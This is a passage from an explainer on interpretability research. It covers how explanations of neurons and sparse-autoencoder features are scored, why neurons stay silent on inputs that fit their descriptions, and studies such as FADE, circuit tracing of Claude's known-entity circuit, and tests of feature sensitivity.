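| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
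| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Only these five passed, and two of the other scores gave mixed results. The results in the first two rows follow from the formulas. Adding labels can't reduce B and doesn't change F, so the explained share B/F never falls. Removing half the labels at random reduces B and C in the same proportion on average, so the sensitivity B/C stays about the same and falls only by chance, in a little under half of cases.

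However, broadening a real explanation adds related pictures rather than random ones. Changing "pet" to "animal", for example, adds bears and monkeys. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier using broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and the same five scores passed.

They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, but adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons made it nearly useless for matching them to their concepts, while the other scores didn't change. In a separate comparison, they used units whose correct explanation was already known to check how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation over all inputs did best, with an average of 0.88 where 1 is perfect. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, and correlation over top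 and random inputs reached only 0.66. Most of those units were in the final layer, so the ranking may be different for neurons in earlier layers.

A score that passes both tests still combines two kinds of error. The "dates" neuron has a sensitivity of 0.60 and an explained share of 0.75, for an F1 score of 0.67. If the two numbers were swapped, the F1 score would be the same, but there would be far fewer silent matches. Anyone interested in silence therefore also needs the sensitivity.

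The tests also don't help find the cause of a silent match. Oikarinen and colleagues treat silent matches as a sign that the explanation is broader than the neuron's true concept. By that definition, if a neuron fires on dates except when a slash suppresses it, its true concept is "dates without a slash". This works for scoring, because a silent match lowers the score whatever caused it, but it doesn't distinguish suppression from a badly chosen word in the explanation.

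### Sixty errors in a million

Most of the failures in the table have a common cause: the scores stop working when a concept is rare. Suppose the "dates" neuron is tested on a million inputs, of which 100 contain a date. As before, it fires on 60 of those and on 20 other inputs. The explanation is wrong about 40 silent matches and 20 unexplained firings, or 60 inputs in total, which gives

accuracy = 999,940 / 1,000,000 = 99.994%.

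The neuron doesn't fire on 40 of the 100 dates, yet the explanation's accuracy is nearly perfect. An explanation that predicted no firings would be wrong only about the 80 firings and would score 99.992%.

A broader explanation, "numbers", fits 1,000 of the million inputs. If it covers the same 60 firings as "dates", it has 940 silent matches instead of 40. For simplicity, the correlation below considers only whether the neuron fires on each input, not how strongly.

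| | "Dates" | "Numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| Silent matches | 40 | 940 |
| Accuracy | 99.994% | 99.904% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.8750 | 0.8745 |
| Explained share | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Correlation | 0.67 | 0.21 |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes when an explanation also fits inputs on which the neuron is silent, even though the measure was designed for lopsided data. It averages the share of firings that fit the explanation and the share of silent inputs that do not. The neuron is silent on 999,920 inputs, so 940 silent inputs that fit the explanation lower the second share by less than 0.1 percentage points. F1, IoU and correlation avoid this problem because inputs that neither fit the explanation nor make the neuron fire barely affect them.

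Oikarinen and colleagues calculated the general case for a neuron that matches its concept exactly and fires on a share γ of inputs. Doubling the labels lowers accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)), and both drops approach zero as the neuron fires less often. F1 falls by 1/3 and IoU by 1/2, however rarely the neuron fires. When neurons fired on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except the explained share detected the extra labels. More scores also passed the test on a set of bird photographs, where each concept appeared in at least 5% of the images, than on other data. The problem is therefore worst for SAE features, which researchers train to fire rarely.

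Rarity also explains what happened to correlation when it used only top and random inputs. For this version, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2% and 25 at random. The added labels are nearly all on silent inputs, so the test can notice them only through the random half. If they cover 1% of inputs, the chance that at least one turns up there is

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%,

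and in simulations the score fell in 22.6% of trials. When they covered 0.1%, the chance was 2.5%, and the score fell in 2.7% of trials. This is the "2001" problem again, with 25 random inputs in place of five. It also gives a good reason why explanations with excellent correlations did so poorly in the audit. Researchers can keep the extra strong inputs if they weight the results to undo the oversampling, but they still need some inputs that fit the explanation and leave the neuron silent.

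### Tests on inputs written to fit

Generating inputs from the explanation solves the shortage. A language model can write 20 sentences about dates in a few seconds, even if dates are rare in the corpus, and any that don't make the neuron fire are silent matches. The audit measured sensitivity this way.

Used alone, though, this test favors explanations that are too narrow. Suppose that 10 of the 100 dates are in March and the "dates" neuron fires on all of them. If someone tests the explanation "dates in March", the neuron will fire on every test sentence. The sensitivity is 1.00, against 0.60 for "dates", even though "dates in March" accounts for only 10 of the 80 firings. Its F1 score would be 0.22.

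Including ordinary text for comparison doesn't necessarily fix this. Such tests usually count the generated inputs as fitting the explanation and all the ordinary text as not fitting, even where it mentions a date in March. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the concept vector is then missing labels. A score that is sensitive to missing labels would be lower because of the tester's omissions, so researchers who generate inputs tend to use scores that ignore them. One such score subtracts the neuron's average activation on ordinary text from its average on the generated inputs. But scores that ignore missing labels also can't show that an explanation is too narrow.

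One solution is to measure each error on the inputs where it is easiest to find. For example, Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity on generated sentences and the share of firings explained on a corpus, then combined the two into an F1 score. Another solution is to have a model judge every input, generated or not.

The measured sensitivity also depends on who writes the inputs. The audit's 64% is a share of GPT-3.5's sentences, and GPT-3.5 may use different words around days of the week than other writers do. If "on Thursday" is more common in ordinary text than in GPT-3.5's sentences, the neuron that fires on a day only after "on" will fail to fire on a smaller share of days in ordinary text than in the test.

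### Low clarity with high purity

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measured the two errors separately for many neurons and SAE features. Their measure of clarity uses generated texts. GPT-4o mini writes texts that express the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary sentences. If P is the probability that a random generated text activates the feature more than a random ordinary sentence does, then

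clarity = |2P − 1|.

For an SAE feature that is silent on nearly all ordinary text, clarity is close to sensitivity. If the feature fires on a share s of the generated texts, those texts activate it more than almost any ordinary sentence does, and the rest tie with ordinary sentences at zero. If ties count as half, P = s + (1 − s)/2, which makes the clarity equal to s. Ordinary neurons are active on many more texts, so their clarity depends more on how the generated texts rank against ordinary ones.

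Purity uses natural text and mostly detects unexplained firings. Puri and colleagues took 500 sentences for each feature, 50 from the strongest activations and 450 spread over the whole range, and had GPT-4o mini rate how clearly each expressed the description. Purity falls when sentences that don't express the description activate the feature strongly. A third measure, responsiveness, applies the clarity formula to the same 500 sentences. Puri and colleagues discarded sentences rated as partial matches, as *Semantic Regexes* (2025) did when it adopted these measures. This makes the ratings cleaner but removes borderline inputs, some of which may be silent matches caused by weak evidence.

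One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its description was just "belt". The description scored high on purity and responsiveness. It scored low on clarity because texts written about belts did not activate the feature. A description that is too broad should produce this pattern when the broader concept is rare. The strongest examples fit the description, and few of the other 450 sentences mention ordinary belts, which would contradict it.

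Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high purity and responsiveness. The averages below are for neurons and SAE features from layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-2b, with 1,000 units sampled for each evaluation. The two SAEs have about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

| Units and source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
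| Neurons, Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 16,000-feature SAE, Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000-feature SAE, Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 16,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

With descriptions from the same pipeline, the smaller SAE's features had higher purity than the neurons but lower clarity: their strong firings fit the description more often, but texts written from the description activated them less reliably. Someone who checked only the strong firings would conclude that the SAE's descriptions were better. Clarity was lower still for the larger SAE, perhaps because it divides concepts more finely than the descriptions do. Showing the explainer 50 strongly activating examples instead of five raised clarity for SAE features only from 0.56 to 0.60, which fits the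 earlier argument that more examples of firing do little to rule out a broad phrase.

The natural-text measures depend on imperfect ratings from GPT-4o mini. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing a description, but on only 79% of those GPT-4o rated as clear matches. Rating errors would affect purity and responsiveness more directly than clarity, because for clarity the description determines which texts count as fitting.

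Puri and colleagues also used the same measures to check scores based on predicted activations for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Among the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had written for its neurons, the 10% with the best prediction scores were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average in purity.

Because the clarity formula takes an absolute value, it also gives high scores to neurons that encode the absence of a concept, which Puri and colleagues criticize earlier methods for overlooking. If texts about a concept reliably push a neuron's activation below its usual level, P is close to 0 and clarity is close to 1, as it would be if the texts reliably raised the activation. A researcher therefore has to look at P itself to tell whether the concept excites the neuron or suppresses it.

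## What keeps a neuron silent inside the network

A neuron is silent because the sum it computed was too low. Anyone who has the network's weights can see which terms raised or lowered that sum.

### Excitation, inhibition and bias

Write z for the pre-activation. Sorting the terms of the weighted sum by sign gives

z = E − I + b.

E is the excitation, the sum of the positive products wᵢxᵢ (weight times input). I is the inhibition, the total size of the negative products, and b is the bias. An input inhibits the neuron when its product is negative. If a neuron's inputs all come from ReLU neurons, whose outputs are never negative, the sign of the weight determines whether an input excites or inhibits it. In a language model, inputs can have either sign, so an input with a negative weight excites the neuron when the input is also negative.

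Suppose the invented "dates" neuron has three inputs, each 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not. The weights are +1 for the name of a month, +1 for a day number and −2 for a quotation. The bias is −1.5.

| The text contains | E | I | b | z | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a day number | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A month alone | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A month and a day number, in a quotation | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
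| None of these | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

A month alone excites the neuron too little to make it fire. A full date in a quotation excites it as much as any other full date, but the quotation cancels that excitation. Text with no month, full date or quotation doesn't excite the neuron at all.

The last two inputs have the same pre-activation, so a researcher who recorded z as well as the output could pick out the month alone but could not tell a quoted date from a text with no date. Those two inputs differ in E and I, so a negative account needs the separate contributions. The researcher can also use these to predict what would change the output. Removing the quotation from the quoted date brings z back to 0.5. The text with no date has no inhibition to remove, and the neuron will fire on it only if someone adds both a month and a day number.

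The bias helps keep the neuron silent on a month alone, since z would be 1 without it. But the bias is the same on every input, so it cannot explain why the neuron fires on one full date and not on another.

Listing each input's contribution separately also helps when two inputs are each enough to keep a neuron silent. Many methods for finding causes are counterfactual, meaning that the researcher changes one thing and checks whether the result changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that such methods can miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. If the "dates" neuron had a fourth input, a slash, with a weight of −2, a quoted date with a slash would give 2 − 4 − 1.5 = −3.5. Removing only the quotation or only the slash would raise this to −1.5, so the output would still be 0. Someone who tried them one at a time might conclude that neither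 mattered, although the list of contributions would show both at −2.

A real neuron has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and none has a label such as "quotation". The arithmetic is easy, but the researcher still has to find out what the inhibiting inputs represent.

### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Researchers often explain a complex detector in an image network by the simpler detectors that excite it. For instance, a rabbit detector takes input from detectors for legs, ears and eyes. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* calls this kind of account "fundamentally incomplete" because it leaves out inhibition, and notes that half of the learned weights in a typical network are negative. That count is weak evidence that inhibition matters, since networks usually start training from random weights, about half of which are already negative,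 but an explanation that lists only the excitatory inputs still leaves out half of the connections.

In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) ask how an image network ensures that an image does not express a given feature. They observe that the standard tools are poorly suited to this question because a ReLU treats positive and negative values differently.

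Attribution is a good example. It extends the product wᵢxᵢ to units further back in the network, by multiplying a unit's activation by the slope of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to it:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ.

In the layer just before the neuron, the slope is the weight, so Aᵢ is exactly wᵢxᵢ. In earlier layers, Aᵢ is an approximation because the slope can change as the input changes. If a researcher uses the slope of the neuron's output instead of the slope of z, every attribution is zero whenever the neuron is silent, as if nothing had influenced it. This happens because a small change to a negative pre-activation, such as −1.5, leaves the output at 0.

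A related problem arises when we look for what inhibits a neuron by collecting the examples with the lowest pre-activations. This method favors examples with a lot of inhibition and no excitation, where the inhibition makes no difference to the output. For the "dates" neuron with its original three inputs, the lowest pre-activation is −3.5, from a quotation with no date. This correctly identifies quotations as inhibiting, but the neuron would have been silent on that text even without the inhibition.

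Hamblin and colleagues argue against relying on these minimum-activation images in a network's late layers, where they are plausibly less informative. The layers after a neuron receive the same 0 whether its pre-activation was −0.1 or −10, so training has little direct effect on how the values below zero are ordered. A late neuron that detects dogs may also be pushed down by a very large number of things, most of them with no particular connection to dogs, so the few images at the bottom of the ranking could look like a random assortment.

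They propose studying "maximally tense" images instead, which excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. For the "dates" neuron, the maximally tense input is the quoted date, where E and I are both 2. For a visual example, imagine a curve detector that fires on an arc shaped like an opening parenthesis and has negative weights from the detectors for arcs that bend the other way. A blank wall leaves it silent because it neither excites nor inhibits the neuron. A closing parenthesis gives it a very low pre-activation, but there is no excitation to suppress. When the two arcs cross in one image, the neuron receives enough excitation to fire, but also the inhibition that stops it.

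Hamblin and colleagues examine such an image by splitting it into an excitatory and an inhibitory component, in a visualization they call a +/− attribution inversion. A neuron can have several inhibitors, and a single tense image may contain only one of them, so a second visualization, the attribution atlas, gives an overview of the different ways images excite and inhibit a feature.

Tense inputs, which combine strong excitation with strong inhibition, are more selective than the near-misses that some pipelines give their explainers. A near-miss only has to resemble the inputs on which the neuron fires, so a month without a day number would qualify even though nothing suppressed the neuron there. The tense-input criterion excludes inputs that only weakly excite the neuron. It also includes some inputs on which the neuron fires because the excitation was larger, and these can reveal an inhibitor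 that silences the neuron on other inputs.

### Inhibition that only cleans up after superposition

Hamblin and colleagues also describe a difficulty with their approach. Under superposition, overlap between features can produce the same attribution pattern as a tense image.

For example, neuron A in one layer outputs 1 for the face of a cat or the front of a car, and 2 for both together. Neuron B outputs 1 for wheels. A cat detector in the next layer has weights of +1 on A and −1 on B, and a bias of −0.5. On a photograph of a cat, its pre-activation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it fires. On a photograph of a car, its pre-activation is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and it is silent.

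The car photograph contains no cat, although its attributions of +1 from A and −1 from B make it look tense. The excitation is interference that arises because A responds to cars as well as cats, and the inhibition from B removes it. It would be wrong to conclude that cars suppress the cat detector, because a photograph of a cat beside a car gives a pre-activation of 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the detector fires. In contrast, adding a quotation to a date does silence the "dates" neuron. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two situations by adding the suspected inhibitor to an input that fits, but not by looking at attributions on a single input.

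Cleaning up can also go wrong. On a photograph of a cat in a bicycle basket, A outputs 1 for the cat and B outputs 1 for the wheels, which gives −0.5, so the detector stays silent. This is a genuine silent match, and the wheels caused it. Wheels affect the cat detector only because the network stores cats and cars in the same neuron.

In a layer of a real network, each feature may overlap slightly with many others, and the network may correct for the resulting interference through small negative weights spread over hundreds of neurons. Such inhibition is measurable but can't be described in a short phrase.

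### Context that arrives through attention

The layers of neurons in a language model process each token separately. Between them are attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention layer has several parts called heads. For every token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then passes on a weighted average of information from them. So a neuron may stay silent at "March 3" because of something the text mentioned a hundred tokens earlier.

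Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how this happens for neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six of the layer's heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text and depend only weakly on which words are in it. Gibson approximated what these heads together contribute to the pre-activation of neuron j as

Σᵢ posᵢ · contribution[j, xᵢ],

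where posᵢ is the share of attention that goes to position i, and contribution[j, xᵢ] is a fixed number for the token xᵢ found there. These numbers come from the model's weights, with one exception. To make the shares add up to 1, a head divides by a total that depends on the text, and Gibson took this total from a single sample called the calibration text. The analysis holds the current token fixed at "the" and its position fixed in the middle of the longest text the model can read.

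The list ranks every token in the vocabulary, so it also shows which tokens push a neuron down. For neuron 704, the tokens that contribute most include "UK", "Labour", "favour" and "programme". At the bottom are "program", "mom", "favor" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English and fires on Commonwealth English. A search through its strongest activations would have turned up British and Australian text, but it would not have shown that American spellings push the neuron down. Gibson identified the neuron without seeing it fire, because it never fired on the calibration text.

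The appendix to Gibson's paper shows how easily a description of a neuron can omit what keeps it silent. Gibson had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, label the neurons from their lists of tokens and told it to leave out the bottom contributions if they were generic. The model labeled this neuron "UK Culture and Governance", and the entry lists only the top tokens. A report on the British Parliament in an American newspaper would fit that label but could well leave the neuron silent.

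Attention also makes another kind of silence possible. In an invented example, each British word contributes 5, each American word −5 and every other word 0. Everything else, including the bias, adds −1, and all tokens get equal shares of attention.

| Preceding text | Contribution of the context | z |
|---|---|---|
| 3 British words, 7 others | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 British words, 2 American words, 5 others | 0.5 | −0.5 |
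| 3 British words, 27 others | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The American words cancel part of the excitation. In the longer text, a researcher who looked for an inhibitor would not find one, because nothing has a negative contribution. The excitation is diluted because the same three British words get a smaller share of the attention.

Normalization can have a similar effect. In this step, the model divides all of a token's numbers by a common scale before passing them to the neurons. If other information at that token increases the scale, the neuron's inputs shrink but its bias stays the same. The "dates" neuron has an excitation of 2 on a full date. If the scale grows by half, the excitation falls to 1.33, which no longer outweighs the bias of −1.5.

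Gibson's approximation is good where it applies. On 1,000 random texts, the median correlation between the approximate and true contributions was 0.95, and the approximation missed a median of 14% of the variance. It does worse on texts with an unusual proportion of very common words. On one such text, a passage from the Bible, it consistently underestimated what the context contributed to a neuron that responds to religious writing. It also covers only six heads in the first layer, where the input is still little more than the tokens themselves. In later layers, the input has already been processed by earlier ones, and one number per token is no longer enough. The instruction to leave out generic bottom tokens also suggests that for some neurons, the weights show which tokens inhibit them, but those tokens have nothing obvious in common.

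### When silence is not zero

Many language models use smoother activation functions than the ReLU. The GELU multiplies z by the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. As *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) puts it, the function weights inputs by their magnitude, whereas the ReLU gates them by their sign. The SiLU is similar but multiplies z by 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both functions turn negative pre-activations into small negative outputs. This is what they would do to the "dates" neuron:

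| The text contains | z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a day number | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| A month alone | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| A month and a day number, in a quotation | −1.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.27 |

With a threshold of zero, the same inputs count as silent under all three functions. But the GELU's output is lower for the month alone than for the quoted date, even though the quoted date has the lower pre-activation. As z decreases below 0, the GELU falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then rises back toward 0, reaching −0.0008 at z = −3.5, so its output is nearly the same for strong suppression and no signal. Gurnee and colleagues often plotted pre-activations because a plot of the outputs would have had an enormous spike around zero from all the highly negative values.

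Some researchers avoid the threshold. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) notes that it is clear when a ReLU neuron is activated but much less clear when a GELU neuron is. It therefore counts a neuron as activated on a short slice of speech if the absolute value of its output is in the top 1% for that slice. Under this definition, a neuron can stop being active because the outputs of other neurons grew, even if its own sum did not change.

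In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the small negative outputs of SiLU neurons can safely be treated as zero in the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They selected neurons whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve. These neurons tend to give widely separated values to otherwise similar inputs, and much of the unusual structure in their distributions is below zero. The researchers replaced every negative pre-activation of the selected neurons with 0 and left the positive ones unchanged, so each neuron could still fire as before.

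When Kong and colleagues did this to 2% of the neurons in each layer, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) doubled in Llama and Mistral. Doubling it in Qwen took 5%. Treating the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. To match the damage from treating the 1% most unusual neurons, they had to treat about 20% of the least unusual ones in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

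The kind of damage also differed. Two of their tests check whether the model finds a grammatical sentence more probable than an ungrammatical one. Accuracy on these dropped sharply when they treated the unusual neurons but held up fairly well when they treated the larger group that had the same effect on perplexity. On eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge with Llama, the error rate rose more for the larger group, by about 11 percentage points on average compared with about 4 for the unusual neurons. In Llama, prediction became harder mainly for punctuation and for words such as determiners and auxiliaries.

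So for some neurons, the pre-activation's value below the threshold affects the rest of the network. An account that only records whether such a neuron fires would miss differences among the inputs on which it is silent, and the model's grammar seems to depend on those differences. Kong and colleagues picked their neurons for being unusual, so the results do not extend to the typical neuron. The results also do not show what lowers the pre-activation on any particular word.

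Neurons in all three models compute the two weighted sums described earlier for Llama-3.1 and apply the SiLU to the first, so they can be silent in further ways. The first sum may be so negative that the SiLU returns almost zero, or the second sum may be close to zero. The first may also be strongly positive while the second is strongly negative, making the output a large negative number. Such a neuron is silent by the definition used here, even though it strongly affects the next layer. To explain its silence, a researcher has to decompose both sums.

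### Known names and the default of declining to answer

The most detailed published case of suppression in a language model involves a question the model could answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a method for tracing how features influence each other and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's neurons by means of sparsely active features. These resemble SAE features, but they stand in for the neurons' computation instead of rewriting a layer's activations. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, in which an edge from feature s to feature t has the value

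A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

the activation of s times the strength of its connection to t. The pre-activation of t is the sum of its incoming edges, and t fires if this exceeds a threshold. Positive edges are excitation and negative ones are inhibition, so the graph performs the same decomposition as the table for the "dates" neuron, with features as the inputs. Unlike raw inputs, many of these features have an interpretation.

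Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognize the name and responded with an apology. The graph for this prompt contained a group of "can't answer" features, which fire when the model responds that it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that fire broadly in any conversation between a user and the assistant excited this group. So did "unknown name" features, which were themselves excited by a generic feature for first names. The model appears to treat questions as unanswerable and names as unfamiliar by default.

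When the question was about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were silent or only weakly active. The model was still in a conversation with a user, so the default excitation should have been present. The graph showed that features related to Michael Jordan had activated features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. This case is like the quoted date, where inhibition cancels excitation, rather than the text with no date.

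Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing activations in the model. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features became inactive and the model named a sport, seemingly at random (one answer was chess). When they inhibited the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

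The same circuit may explain a mistake. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. The situation fitted the description "can't answer", but some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized the name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known entity" and "known answer" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. The researchers therefore had an input that fitted a feature's description, a source of inhibition that kept the feature less active, and an experiment that removed the inhibition.

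Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations to have interesting effects, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, but do not claim to know how common they are.

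### Choosing which silent features to examine

An attribution graph normally includes only the features that are active on the prompt, on the order of a hundred per token out of tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues say the method depends on this, because nobody could read a graph that included every feature. As a result, suppressed features are missing from the graph, and so are the negative edges that suppressed them. A graph of the Jordan prompt would not ordinarily show the "can't answer" features that had fallen silent.

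Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect that it matters, but they lack a good way to find candidates otherwise. Nearly all inactive features have nothing to do with the prompt, as when a feature for dates is inactive on text with no date. The task is to find the few that would have fired if something had not stopped them.

Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by comparing pairs of prompts. The Batkin and Jordan prompts have the same form but differ in whether the model knows the person, so a feature that is active on one and silent on the other is worth examining. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be important in future work, but someone has to think of the right pair. They also suggest an automatic search that would remove active features one at a time and collect the inactive features that start to fire, which are "one ablation away" from being active.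 This search would find the "dates" neuron on a quoted date but miss it on a quoted date with a slash, where two features must be removed before the neuron fires. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes this problem of several sufficient causes.

Inhibition is hard to read directly from the connections between features, without looking at individual prompts, because many of these connections are interference from superposition and have no function. One way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that tend to fire together, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this would also discard important inhibition. The more completely one feature suppresses another, the less often the two fire together, and the more likely the filter is to remove their connection.

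The method also fixes attention patterns and the normalization scale for each prompt at their values in the original model, so that a feature's pre-activation is a simple sum. The graphs therefore don't explain why the model attended to some words more than others. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. For the same reason, if a feature is silent because other words drew attention away from the evidence for it, the graph may show a weak positive edge and no inhibition.

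Even a complete graph would describe the transcoder, which only approximates the model. Error nodes in the graph represent the part of the model's activations that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They have no interpretation and no inputs, so inhibition from an error node can't be traced further back. A feature can also be silent without the model having suppressed it, because a more specific feature may have fired in its place, as the one for "short" did.

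## Sparse autoencoder features that miss inputs they seem to cover

The SAE feature for words beginning with S does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. This silence may not reflect anything the model does, because the model does not use the SAE's output. When a feature does not fire on an input that fits its description, the description may be too broad, as with a neuron, but the SAE may also have learned a feature with a gap in it.

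### Why features looked easier to describe

Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to avoid polysemantic neurons. If each feature stands for a single direction, it should have a single meaning that a short phrase can describe.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts, and the features were much easier to interpret. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 of each and predict their activations from the explanations, and the predictions were more accurate for the features. Most features did not closely match any single earlier neuron. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in an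 earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

These comparisons mostly reward units whose firings have something in common, so they reveal little about silent matches.

### What Anthropic measured in 2023 and 2024

The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 is easy to check because software can recognize the script from its characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature barely fired to 98% where its activation was above 5.

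The paper does not report the feature's sensitivity, but it gives a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activations and the presence of the script, over about 40 million tokens. If both were recorded only as zeros and ones, the correlation for a rare concept would be close to the square root of the product of sensitivity and explained share. With an explained share of 0.81, the sensitivity would be about 0.68. This is only a rough guide, because the correlation also depends on how strongly the feature fired.

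Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic feature was silent on the prefix "al-". The model's tokenizer also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. The feature fired only on the second token, and a different feature fired on the first. They report that other features often explain the rare gaps in a main feature, but they had picked features that were easy to test.

The concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet were harder to test, since no list of characters defines "transit infrastructure". Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 firings of each of four features fitted the feature's description, and the strong firings all fitted well. They did not quantify sensitivity, explaining that it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias and that many features may represent something narrower than their descriptions suggest. As a basic check, they gave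 Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature fired strongly each time. These sentences are very clear instances of the concept, so the check does not show whether the feature misses less obvious ones.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out describing it as a general typo detector. Further tests showed that it also fired on other errors in code, such as division by zero. The paper does not establish that the feature covers every kind of code error, and it suggests that many features probably work together to represent them.

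Some concepts may have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. The SAE may still represent a missing borough by combining broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

In July 2024, *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, by Turner, Jermyn and Batson, tested the same four features on existing text, to avoid the bias of generated text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets for each concept from 0 to 10, and the test used those rated 9 or 10. Each snippet was 128 tokens long, and a feature counted as firing if it fired on at least one token. The bridge turned up too rarely to test. The other three features were silent on most of the snippets in which their concept was present. The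 feature for brain sciences did not fire on a passage about how axons regrow in the central nervous system, which Claude had rated 10. The feature for popular tourist attractions missed a description of Angkor Wat.

Other features filled some of these gaps. For example, one tended to fire close to the word "brain", where the original feature was often silent. Another fired in every snippet rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions, although it missed some with lower ratings. Turner and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity of one feature doesn't show how well the whole SAE represents a concept. But they could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining interpretable features.

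Some of these misses may come from inaccurate descriptions rather than from the SAE. The strongest examples for the brain sciences feature were mostly people discussing neuroscience books and courses. If the feature represents that kind of discussion, it should stay silent on a technical passage about axons. A test that starts from a description cannot distinguish a faulty feature from an inaccurate description.

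### Testing a feature without describing it

Tian and colleagues avoided the problem by not using descriptions of features. They collected 15 short excerpts on which a feature fired, including the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. Each excerpt contained the token on which the feature fired and ten tokens on either side. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write ten new texts similar to the excerpts. They ran these texts through the original model and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts on which it fired.

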